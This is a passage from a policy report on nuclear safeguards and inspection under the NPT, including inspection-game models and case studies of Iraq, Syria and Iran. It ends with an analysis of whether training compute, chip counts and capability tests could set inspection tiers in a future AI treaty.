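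Neither study measures the effect of unequal inspection. Every non-weapon state in the NPT faces the same inequality, so there is no group with fairer terms to compare them with. The additional protocol has the same problem, because Indonesia, which has a protocol, and Brazil, which does not, face the same exemption for weapon states. A study could show which kinds of states accept protocols, such as those that buy reactors or have American protection, but not how many more would accept one if the weapon states had no exemption.

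### Refusing the additional protocol

At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73%) had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the comprehensive agreement. Four had neither, and two of those, Guinea and Somalia, brought both into force in 2026, according to the European Union. The number of states with a protocol is high, given that the IAEA approved the model protocol only in 1997 and no state has to accept it.

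Growth has slowed, though. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 138 protocols in operation in December 2021, including those of the weapon states, and the IAEA counted 144 by mid-2025.

Some of the remaining states are small, have no nuclear industry and may never have had the staff to do the paperwork. Algeria signed its protocol in 2018, more than 13 years after the IAEA's Board approved it, and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Algeria probably does not object on principle, since it signed.

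Brazil and Egypt object on principle to adopting an additional protocol. Brazil says that non-weapon states have met their obligations while the weapon states have not disarmed, so it will not accept new ones. It also has a practical reason to refuse, since the protocol would give inspectors more access around the centrifuges it hid at Resende. Egypt ties its refusal to Israel's uninspected reactor at Dimona. That refusal has not stopped Russia from building four power reactors in Egypt.

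Several critics of the NPT's inequality have accepted an Additional Protocol, including South Africa and Indonesia, both leading members of the non-aligned group. Their governments say much the same things about disarmament as Brazil's does. So resentment of the weapon states does not by itself lead governments to refuse a protocol. They seem to refuse when they also have something to protect, or when they want a concession on another matter, as Egypt does from Israel.

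States that accept protocols may do so in return for nuclear cooperation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that states ratify to strengthen the regime or to satisfy countries that require it for cooperation on nuclear energy. The United Arab Emirates, for example, brought its protocol into force in 2010, after the United States made one a condition of nuclear trade.

Opponents have done better at stopping the protocol from becoming compulsory. At the 2010 conference to review the NPT, many non-weapon states, especially non-aligned ones, were not ready to make it universal, even though the United States and Russia had signed New START weeks earlier (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016). The first draft of the 2026 conference document called a comprehensive agreement and a protocol together the "enhanced verification standard" for a state that had both.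 Soldier of the Pen's *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the drafts, notes with regret that this line disappeared. The last version still encouraged states to conclude protocols, but it opened by recalling that each state's decision was voluntary and sovereign.

### The quarrel over the state-level concept

Under its state-level concept, the IAEA plans inspections around a country's whole nuclear industry. The agency's staff developed the concept as a way of using powers they already had, so states cannot opt out of it, although they can decline the additional protocol. Russia began to attack the concept in 2012. Its diplomats said that the staff had gone ahead without proper approval from member states, and that judgements about a state "as a whole" would let political opinion into what should be technical work.

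The Russians were particularly worried about information from outside the inspection system. The IAEA may use satellite images, trade records and intelligence that governments hand over. Only some governments have good intelligence services, and most of those that share their findings are Western, so the agency could scrutinize the West's opponents most closely. Argentina, Brazil, Iran and other states shared some of these concerns.

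Member states asked the IAEA's Director General for an explanation in September 2012. His report the next year did not satisfy them, and he produced a much longer one in 2014. In that report, the agency promised that the concept would not give states new legal duties, and that the agency would consult states as it drew up their plans and rely on objective factors. The dispute then died down, although Russia did not withdraw its criticism.

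Russia defended the inspected states, although the concept barely affected Russia itself. It has no comprehensive agreement, and the IAEA checks only one storage site there. Its relations with the West were also worsening, and it was building Iran's power reactor. Still, the worry about intelligence was reasonable. The United States had gone to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons that did not exist, after its officials passed on claims about a nuclear programme there, which IAEA inspectors found to be false.

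No state left the NPT or gave up a protocol over the concept, but critics slowed the IAEA down and won limits on how it could use its judgement. The European Union's June 2026 statement to the Board supports the concept but asks for more information as the agency develops it, so even governments that support it want to know how the agency chooses whom to inspect.

### Paying for unequal duties

In the bargaining theory, a treaty's other benefits can outweigh the burden of unequal duties. Let B be what a state gains from a treaty, C what it loses by accepting inspection and giving up the weapon, and R the weight it puts on being treated unfairly. The state joins if B is greater than C + R. Unfairness therefore changes its decision only when the net gain, B − C, is positive but smaller than R.

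Most countries are far outside that range. Costa Rica has no weapon to give up and very little to inspect, and it gains from its neighbours' restraint, so it would join on almost any terms. Israel would probably stay out whatever the terms were. Unequal terms matter most for countries such as West Germany, Japan and Brazil in the 1960s and 1970s, which had large industries and real doubts about joining. For these countries, negotiators can reduce C, as they did with strategic points, or raise B with trade, security guarantees or promises of disarmament.

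These payments differ in how well they last:

- Technical help is the easiest to deliver. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly Western governments, counts 146 IAEA members that have taken part in the agency's technical cooperation. But the IAEA also helps members outside the NPT, including Pakistan, so a state does not have to join to receive it.
- Nuclear trade was worth more when suppliers kept it for states under full inspection. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from that condition. Countries that had accepted full inspection to get the same trade could fairly ask what they had gained by it.
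- Security guarantees can fail. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.
- Disarmament is the payment the non-weapon states can least enforce. Until 1995 they could threaten to let the treaty expire. That year they agreed to extend it indefinitely, in return for new commitments on disarmament and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The region still has no such zone, and in 2013 an Egyptian delegation walked out of an NPT meeting in protest.

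Ukraine has stayed in the treaty, although the bargain alone would not have kept it there. It still cooperates with inspectors in wartime, as the European Union noted in June. If it left, it would lose the Western support it depends on, so the benefits that keep a state in a treaty can differ from those that brought it in. A government that feels cheated can also stay and refuse anything new, which is less harmful to it than leaving.

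*A Broken Bargain* (2026), an essay from BASIC, a British think tank that works on nuclear disarmament, puts more weight on broken promises. It argues that the treaty's duties to disarm and not to acquire weapons depend on each other. It says the treaty loses legitimacy when New START expires without a successor while the pressure stays on Iran, North Korea and states that might seek nuclear weapons later. The essay distinguishes this from a loss of legal force. It gives no example of a government that changed its policy because of the imbalance, but a slow loss of goodwill would be hard to trace to any one decision.

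### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties review the NPT about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks in New York, they failed for the third time in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his fourth draft to the parties because he saw there was no consensus.

The main obstacle was a paragraph, which Viet had left in brackets, stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham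 House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Analysts disagree about how much the Iran paragraph contributed to the deadlock. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 over the Middle East zone and in 2022 over Ukraine. On that reading, unequal duties had little to do with the outcome. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, replies that the focus on Iran hides the weakness of the draft itself. Chatham House thinks the draft might have failed anyway, because Russia wanted to drop the text on North Korea's weapons and South Korea objected.

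The drafts support Wan on the weakness of the text. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the fourth version had lost several passages aimed at the weapon states:

- criticism of states that modernise and expand their arsenals;
- a call for a successor to New START;
- references to a halt in making material for bombs;
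- the principle that extending the treaty forever does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons forever.

After four weeks of drafting, the weapon states would have promised less on disarmament in exchange for smaller concessions from the non-weapon states on the additional protocol. Still, the American delegate said he had been ready to accept the fourth version, and no delegation is on record as refusing it because inspection was unequal.

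The attacks on Iran's sites may do more damage to the bargain than the missing document. The IAEA had been inspecting those sites under Iran's agreement. A government considering opening more of its industry to inspectors may ask what protection inspection gives it, and whether the information it hands over could help an attacker choose targets. Iran's breaches make it a poor spokesman for this argument, but other governments can raise it too.

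After the conference closed, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the parties' legal obligations remained. She also told the weapon states they were wrong to assume that others would keep their commitments if the weapon states neglected theirs. The next review conference will be in 2031.

### Obstructing and leaving

Iran shows how a state resisting inspectors can use a complaint about bias. In 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) reports that the government justified this by saying the United States, France, Germany and Britain had abused the agency for political ends. Iran also told NPT members that inspectors had visited it 448 times in 2022, more than Japan and Canada together.

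Iran received unusually heavy inspection, but inspectors had also found uranium particles at places it had not declared. It complained mostly about Western pressure and cited the weapon states' exemption as a supporting argument. By June 2026 it was letting inspectors into only the Bushehr power plant, according to a joint statement by those four governments in FCDO's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The United States and Israel had bombed Iran twice by then, which is a more obvious reason for restricting inspectors than unequal treatment.

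North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Early in 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites, because its measurements suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea accused the agency of bias and gave notice of withdrawal. It suspended that notice after talks with the United States, then revived it in 2003. IAEA inspectors have had no access to the country since April 2009. The timing suggests that North Korea left because inspectors had caught it, and that equal terms would not have kept it in the treaty.

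### What would settle the question

Better evidence would come from cases where the inequality changes and little else does. The cut-off treaty could provide such a case. If the weapon states accepted the same inspection of their enrichment plants as everyone else, and Brazil or Egypt then ratified an additional protocol without getting a trade deal or a regional concession, that would be strong evidence that inequality had been holding them back. If they still refused, their objection to inequality would look more like a pretext.

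For older cases, cabinet papers from Bonn, Tokyo, Brasília and New Delhi might show whether ministers talked about unfairness as much in private as in public. If officials privately argued about centrifuge secrets or the Chinese bomb and used the word "discriminatory" only in speeches, that would support the bargaining account.

The losses a state accepted to keep refusing are also evidence of how strong its motives were. India went without most foreign nuclear trade for over 30 years after its 1974 test, which suggests strong motives but does not show whether they concerned fairness or China. Brazil and Egypt have given up much less. The Nuclear Suppliers Group accepts Brazil's regional arrangement in place of a protocol, and Egypt found a reactor supplier that did not require one. If all suppliers required the protocol, Brazil and Egypt would have to decide whether the principle mattered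 more to them than foreign nuclear trade.

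## Does lighter inspection leave violations unseen?

Because Brazil and Egypt refuse the additional protocol, the IAEA can vouch only for the nuclear material they declare. Thirty other states were in the same position in 2025. Each year the agency sets out how far it can vouch for every country it inspects. These are its results for 2025, drawn from Sada Elbalad's account and the European Union's statement to the Board:

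| Group | States | What the IAEA could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Additional protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material did |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material did |
| Original small quantities protocol | 11 | Nothing |
| Iran | 1 | Nothing about material previously declared at several plants |
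| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Listed items stayed in peaceful use |
| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at selected plants did, or its owners lawfully withdrew it |

The IAEA counts this as a conclusion for 179 of the 190 states, all but the 11 with the original protocol. China is among the 179, although the agency applied safeguards at only two Chinese plants in 2024. The 11 may have almost no nuclear material, so the total is a poor guide to where a violation could go unseen.

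Inspectors can miss something because a state hides an activity it had to declare, holds too little for anyone to check, has a status that exempts it from inspection, or shuts the inspectors out. Light inspection explains only some of these cases.

### Sites that nobody declared

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA, whose inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to count reactor fuel. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were developing machines that use large magnets to separate uranium-235. The inspectors had no right to enter those buildings at will. They found the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

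More visits to the declared fuel would not have uncovered the magnets, but they might have mattered for another part of the programme. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected fuel and make a single bomb by about April 1991. Inspectors counted the fuel that November and found it all there. With visits so far apart, Iraq might have extracted the uranium before the next count if the war had not stopped the effort.

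Syria is a purer case of a hidden site. The only reactor it had declared was a small research reactor near Damascus with about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium. The model agreement allows at most one routine inspection a year for such a reactor. Meanwhile, Syria was building a much larger reactor in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Israeli jets destroyed it in September 2007, when it was nearly complete. Murphy (2026) reports that the IAEA confirmed Syria had also made the fuel for that reactor and should have declared both.

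The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said Syria's reactor was "never declared" and "always denied" (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). *Syria*, a British statement to the Board (Farrey, 2026), says the agency's questions stayed open for fifteen years. They were settled only after the government changed. Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and his successors gave inspectors unrestricted access (Arms Control Association, 2025). In July 2026 the new government wrote to the agency about newly discovered nuclear material (Arms Control Association, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). The next month inspectors visited Deir ez-Zor and a second site that the Syrians had pointed out.

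The agency reported about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. That is about seven significant quantities, and the metal had stayed hidden for nearly 19 years after the air strike.

Syria's chemical declaration was also incomplete. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which it gave up under close international supervision. OPCW staff then found traces of nerve agents that did not match the declaration. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, more than three years after it was supposed to have declared everything.

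Any rule that allocates inspectors by declared holdings would have given Syria's nuclear programme very low priority. Giving it top priority would have helped very little, because the extra inspectors would have gone to the small declared reactor near Damascus. In the chemical case, Syria already received about as much attention as the OPCW gives any country. In both cases, inspectors needed a way to find undeclared sites and a right to enter them.

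### Too little to check

The main worry about states with the original small quantities protocol is that the IAEA knows too little about them, more than any known concealment. The IAEA has no initial report from them and no right to check, so it draws no conclusion about them. It counted 15 such states in its statement for 2024 and 11 a year later.

In 2010 an exile news organisation published a defector's photographs of equipment in Myanmar that a former IAEA inspector judged to be for nuclear work. Other analysts were doubtful, and the government denied the claim. Under a normal agreement the IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but Myanmar had the original protocol, which suspended that provision too, so the agency could do little more than write letters.

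Under the original protocol, a state could enter the light tier on its own word. The revised protocol still involves very few visits, but the state has to report what it holds and inspectors may check. If that keeps large holdings out of the light tier, the small number of visits may do no harm. We can't tell from the original protocol whether so few visits leave violations unseen, because the IAEA collects almost no data under it.

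### Exempt by status

China has stopped publishing its civil plutonium holdings, which it last reported as 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016. Since then it has been building two fast reactors in Fujian and reprocessing plants in Gansu. A fast reactor can breed plutonium very well suited to weapons, and a reprocessing plant can extract it. None of these facilities was under IAEA safeguards in 2024.

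China broke no rule when it stopped reporting its plutonium, since the reports are voluntary and the NPT does not limit how much it holds. So inspectors have not missed a violation there. But other governments have lost an easy source of reassurance when they would have wanted it most, and must estimate China's stock from satellite pictures and the size of its plants.

The other weapon states also have unlisted or unselected plants, and Nuclear Engineering International notes that the IAEA lacks access to some nuclear facilities in each of the five. These gaps would matter far more under a fissile material cut-off treaty, or under an AI treaty that bound the leading states.

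### Inspectors shut out

Until June 2025 Iran was among the most heavily inspected countries in the world. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to go there on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

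The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February inspectors had returned at least once to every declared facility that the bombing had not damaged, except an unfinished power station with no nuclear material. Iran had not let them into any of the damaged facilities. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

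IAEA inspectors cannot reach the uranium that worries governments most. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, and at the end of July 2025 it told Iran that a check was already overdue. It has seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored some of the uranium. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new enrichment plant was, but adds that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion.

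The IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend its agreement, but the agency cannot force its way in. It can report to its Board, which can go to the Security Council, as it did in September 2026, some 15 months after the first strikes. Iran had already stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2021, along with the rule that a state must submit a plant's design as soon as it decides to build. If Iran had kept to that rule, the agency should have known about the Isfahan plant well before the day the war started.

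Iran's declared plants were in the heaviest tier, so light routine inspection doesn't explain the gap. Anyone has a figure like 440.9 kilograms only because of the years of heavy inspection. But a treaty that relies on frequent visits also has to plan for the visits stopping, because the more its members depend on monthly checks, the sooner their information becomes unreliable when the checks end.

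### How much inspection deters a violator?

Past failures can't show how many inspections would have been enough. Game theorists have worked on that question since the test-ban talks. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed a case in which a state can cheat once over several periods and an inspector has fewer visits than periods.

The smallest version has two periods and one visit, and the state can see whether the inspector has used the visit. Suppose the state gains as much from cheating undetected as it loses if caught. The inspector does best to use the visit in the first period with a probability of one in three, and otherwise save it. If both sides play well, the state cheats successfully four times in nine, is caught once in nine, and complies the rest of the time. The visit deters cheating only until it is used, which is close to Arthur Dean's reason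 for thinking that the Americans would never dare to use the last inspection in their quota.

Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by announcing the odds of a visit in advance and sticking to them. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this inspector leadership in their 2002 review, *Inspection Games*. Publishing a treaty's inspection tiers is a form of this approach.

Suppose a violator gains G if undetected and loses P if caught, and an inspection always detects a violation. If the chance of inspection is p, the violator's expected gain is (1 − p) × G − p × P, which is zero or less when p is at least G ÷ (G + P).

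A treaty might cover five top sites, where cheating would be worth 4, and fifty lower sites, where it would be worth 0.25, with a penalty of 1 at every site. Each top site would then need a 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 chance of inspection, and each lower site a 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2 chance.

| Rule | Chance at each top site | Chance at each lower site | Inspections | Who still gains by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
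| Two tiers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 14 | Nobody |
| Same chance for all | 0.8 | 0.8 | 44 | Nobody |
| Same chance for all, 14 inspections | 0.25 | 0.25 | 14 | Top sites, about 2.7 each |
| Top tier only | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | Lower sites, 0.25 each |

So the tiered rule does the same job as the uniform one with less than a third of the inspections. If the lower tier gets no inspections at all, every operator there can cheat for free. (At exactly these odds a violator is indifferent, so a real treaty would set them slightly higher.)

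Ten of the 14 inspections go to the lower tier because it has so many sites. Some governments complain that most OPCW industry inspections take place at plants that make no scheduled chemicals. A sensible rule could produce that result for the same reason. Whether the OPCW's rule is sensible depends on how much a violator could gain at those plants, which can't be determined from the number of inspections.

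### When the assumptions fail

Real inspections miss some violations. Suppose each visit has only a 50% chance of catching a violation that is there. Each lower site then needs a 40% chance of a visit, or 20 visits in all. Two visits to a top site catch 75% of violations and three catch 87.5%, so reaching 80% takes an average of 2.4 visits per site, or 12 for the five sites. The total rises from 14 visits to 32.

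This assumes that a second visit has a new chance of detecting a violation. At Resende the screens hid the same centrifuges every time, so later visits would miss whatever the screens had concealed on the first. In that case, better access would help far more than extra visits.

Inspectors also raise false alarms, because they have to choose how large a gap between the books and the measured stock to treat as suspicious. If the IAEA checked 1,400 places once a year and accepted a 1% chance of a false alarm at each, it would wrongly suspect about 14 operators a year. A stricter test would catch more thefts but also accuse more innocent operators, and a government that has been falsely accused a few times may stop cooperating.

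The penalty for a violation may be smaller than the treaty suggests. Iran's referral to the Security Council took over a year, and a state that watched this might reasonably expect a fairly small penalty itself. If the penalty falls from 1 to 0.25, deterring violations requires a 0.5 chance of inspection at each lower-tier site and about 0.94 at each top-tier site. That takes about 30 inspections instead of 14, with most of the increase in the lower tier.

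Putting a site in the wrong tier can do more damage. Suppose one of the fifty lower-tier sites could give its owner a gain of 4. At a 0.2 chance of inspection, the owner's expected gain from cheating is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 = 3. The old protocols allowed this error because nobody checked who qualified, and an AI treaty could come to make the same error if a fixed computing threshold went out of date.

The formula doesn't help with sites that inspectors don't know about, where the chance of a routine visit is zero. Suppose building in secret lowers the violator's payoff by 1. With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 1, it will still build in secret unless the chance of discovery is at least (4 − 1) ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.6. Raising the chance of inspection at its declared sites from 0.8 to 1 doesn't change that threshold. Once the declared sites have enough inspection, an additional inspector is more useful working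 on satellite images, trade records and short-notice visits elsewhere. The IAEA makes roughly this trade under integrated safeguards. This also suggests that a modest difference in routine visits between tiers matters less than whether the lighter tier has accepted the additional protocol.

### What would settle the question

Any list of missed violations includes only those that someone eventually found. Iraq's came to light after it lost a war, and Syria's after its government fell. A state in a light inspection tier that cheated without going through a similar upheaval would not appear on the list.

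Random audits would help measure how many violations lighter inspection misses. Tax authorities do something similar when they pick a few ordinary returns and check every line to learn how much cheating their usual methods miss. Each year, a treaty body could choose some lightly inspected sites at random, inspect them fully, and publish how often it found something undeclared. If the rate was no higher than at heavily inspected sites, the case against light inspection would be much weaker. But thirty clean audits would still be consistent with about one site in ten cheating, and it would take about 300 to lower that to one in a hundred. Like routine inspections, audits would also miss sites that nobody has declared.

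The IAEA may already have some evidence on whether lighter inspection leaves violations unseen. When a state switches from the original small quantities protocol to the revised one, it has to report its nuclear material. Dozens of states have done so since 2005, and the agency could publish how many turned out to hold more than the protocol allows.

Syria's files could show whether violators weigh the odds of being caught, as the game theory assumes. If Assad's officials discussed how likely inspectors were to find the reactor, and chose its site or timing accordingly, then changing those odds should change behaviour elsewhere. If they never considered inspectors, more visits would not have deterred them. A more direct test will be possible in Iran when inspectors get back into the tunnels at Isfahan, where they can weigh the uranium and compare it with the IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kilograms.

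## Can AI capability be measured well enough to set inspection?

The IAEA can plan its checks on the uranium at Isfahan by weight, because the amount a bomb needs doesn't change. Nobody has such a figure for AI, so a treaty would have to use a substitute. The three serious candidates are the compute a developer uses to train a model, the chips a party holds, and the model's performance in tests. Inspectors can measure the first two fairly well, but test results more directly reflect the danger that a treaty is meant to control.

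### Training compute

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, makes the case for using compute. It argues that frontier AI requires compute, and that the amount used in the largest training runs has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. The data centres are big enough to notice. Governments can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Chips can also be counted, and a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

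Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describe two ways to estimate the compute in a training run. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they reach. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If 10,000 of them run at 40% of that speed, they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

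The other method estimates training compute from the model. Engineers usually multiply the number of its parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trained on, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The estimate is harder to make for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. An inspector can compare the two estimates, much as the IAEA compares a plant's books with its measured stock, and ask about any large gap.

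Compute also gives early warning, because developers have to reserve chips before training starts. Erben and colleagues propose that a developer give notice when it commits those resources. The IAEA gets a similar warning when a state reports the design of a nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build.

These estimates are reliable when the developer is honest. It is much harder to check that a state has reported every run. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Governments would need to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre that all sides trust. The UN board reports that expert estimates for hardware checks between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars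 to "total impossibility".

### Chips held

Counting chips needs much less new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper says this could start almost immediately if governments gave access. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that thinks advanced AI could kill everyone and wants governments to stop its development.

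Operators could also log what each chip does. Inspectors would re-run some of the logged work on machines that both sides trust, then check whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. These hours would be the equivalent of unaccounted-for plutonium at a reprocessing plant.

A chip stock also has something like a conversion time. The table shows how long H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take to complete runs of three sizes, assuming large groups of chips work as efficiently as small ones.

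| H100 chips | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 32 days | 8 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 19 hours |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 8 hours | 2 hours |

If the time between inspections should be about as long as the shortest possible violation, monthly inspections would suit a site with 10,000 chips and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, monthly inspections would be far too infrequent, so inspectors would need logs and instruments that report continuously.

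Inspectors can't tell from a chip count what the chips are doing, because most chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other and slow links to everything else. The group could still run a finished model but couldn't exchange data with other chips fast enough to help with a large training run.

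A cheating state could also divide a training run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a site size that might matter. They recommend tracking chips from the factory, where the supply chain is narrow, instead of searching for hidden buildings. A state could still rent computing capacity abroad, which the UN board names as a way around checks that depend on location.

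### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

A widely cited 2024 study found that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. If that rate holds, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP will take 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. At a factor of 6 each year, it would take 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. As the table shows, a thousand chips could do that last run in eight days, while the original run would take them most of a year.

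The figure of 6× comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on one scale of capability. They then wrote a model's capability as:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Let k measure how much extra training compute helps, and b the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach last year's capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). Ho and colleagues estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives a reduction of about 6× a year. But they had to estimate k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the estimates differ so much between families that the true reduction could be anywhere from 1× (no improvement) to 50× a year.

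Other recent estimates are higher and just as uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10× a year in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) studies how fast others reach a level that some model has already reached. One way of averaging its data gives 60× a year and another gives 16×. Its overall forecast for the next year is 20×.

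| Source | Central yearly reduction | Range | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10²³ |
| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.5 × 10²² |

The ranges are all very wide, though not strictly comparable, since some are 95% intervals and others 80%. Under Epoch AI's range, the compute needed after two years could be anywhere from 4 × 10²¹ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of 625, so a treaty body that updated its threshold from these studies would be guessing.

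The data can also give absurd estimates of progress. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training would become about 244 million (5¹²) times more efficient in a year.

A threshold might last longer than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the biggest gains appear only at large scale, so small developers benefit much less than those at the frontier. In one of the study's experiments, reported by Epoch AI, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the claim about frontier models rests on a very long extrapolation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier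 AI Models* (2025) adds that researchers need compute to test new methods, so a treaty that limited compute might also slow algorithmic progress.

This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's finding that followers catch up quickly. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, may be part of the explanation. Epoch AI cites the early case of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If distillation explains much of the catching up, a small developer's progress depends on access to another developer's frontier model, and a treaty could reduce that access.

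The threshold would still have to come down at some point. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that lowering it would bring ever smaller groups of chips under inspection. If one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably stop working altogether.

### Capability that the training count leaves out

Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the main rules that use compute thresholds and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference, the compute used to run a finished model. It draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to get frontier capability from below the line:

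- fine-tune a smaller model, which means training it a little more on selected data;
- reuse parts of existing models;
- expand an existing model;
- let the model use much more compute when it answers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. It also quotes Sara Hooker, a prominent critic of compute thresholds, who calls fixed ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The capability gains from fine-tuning can be large. In one estimate listed by Epoch AI, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with roughly ten times the training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below a 10²⁵ threshold, could then match an older model well above it.

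Open-weight models are harder to police because anyone can download their parameters. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models, came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. Anyone with a copy of a published model can fine-tune it or run it for longer, and inspectors cannot recall the copies.

A rule that ranked models by training compute would have put Grok 4 in a stricter tier than GPT-5, although Ho and colleagues rate GPT-5 as slightly more capable. Compute can't rank two frontier laboratories, though it can separate them from a university department.

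Counting chips helps with some of this, because a company needs many chips to run millions of copies of a model or to run each copy on a problem for days. A treaty that based inspection on chip stocks would cover that activity even if nobody trained a new model.

### Testing the model itself

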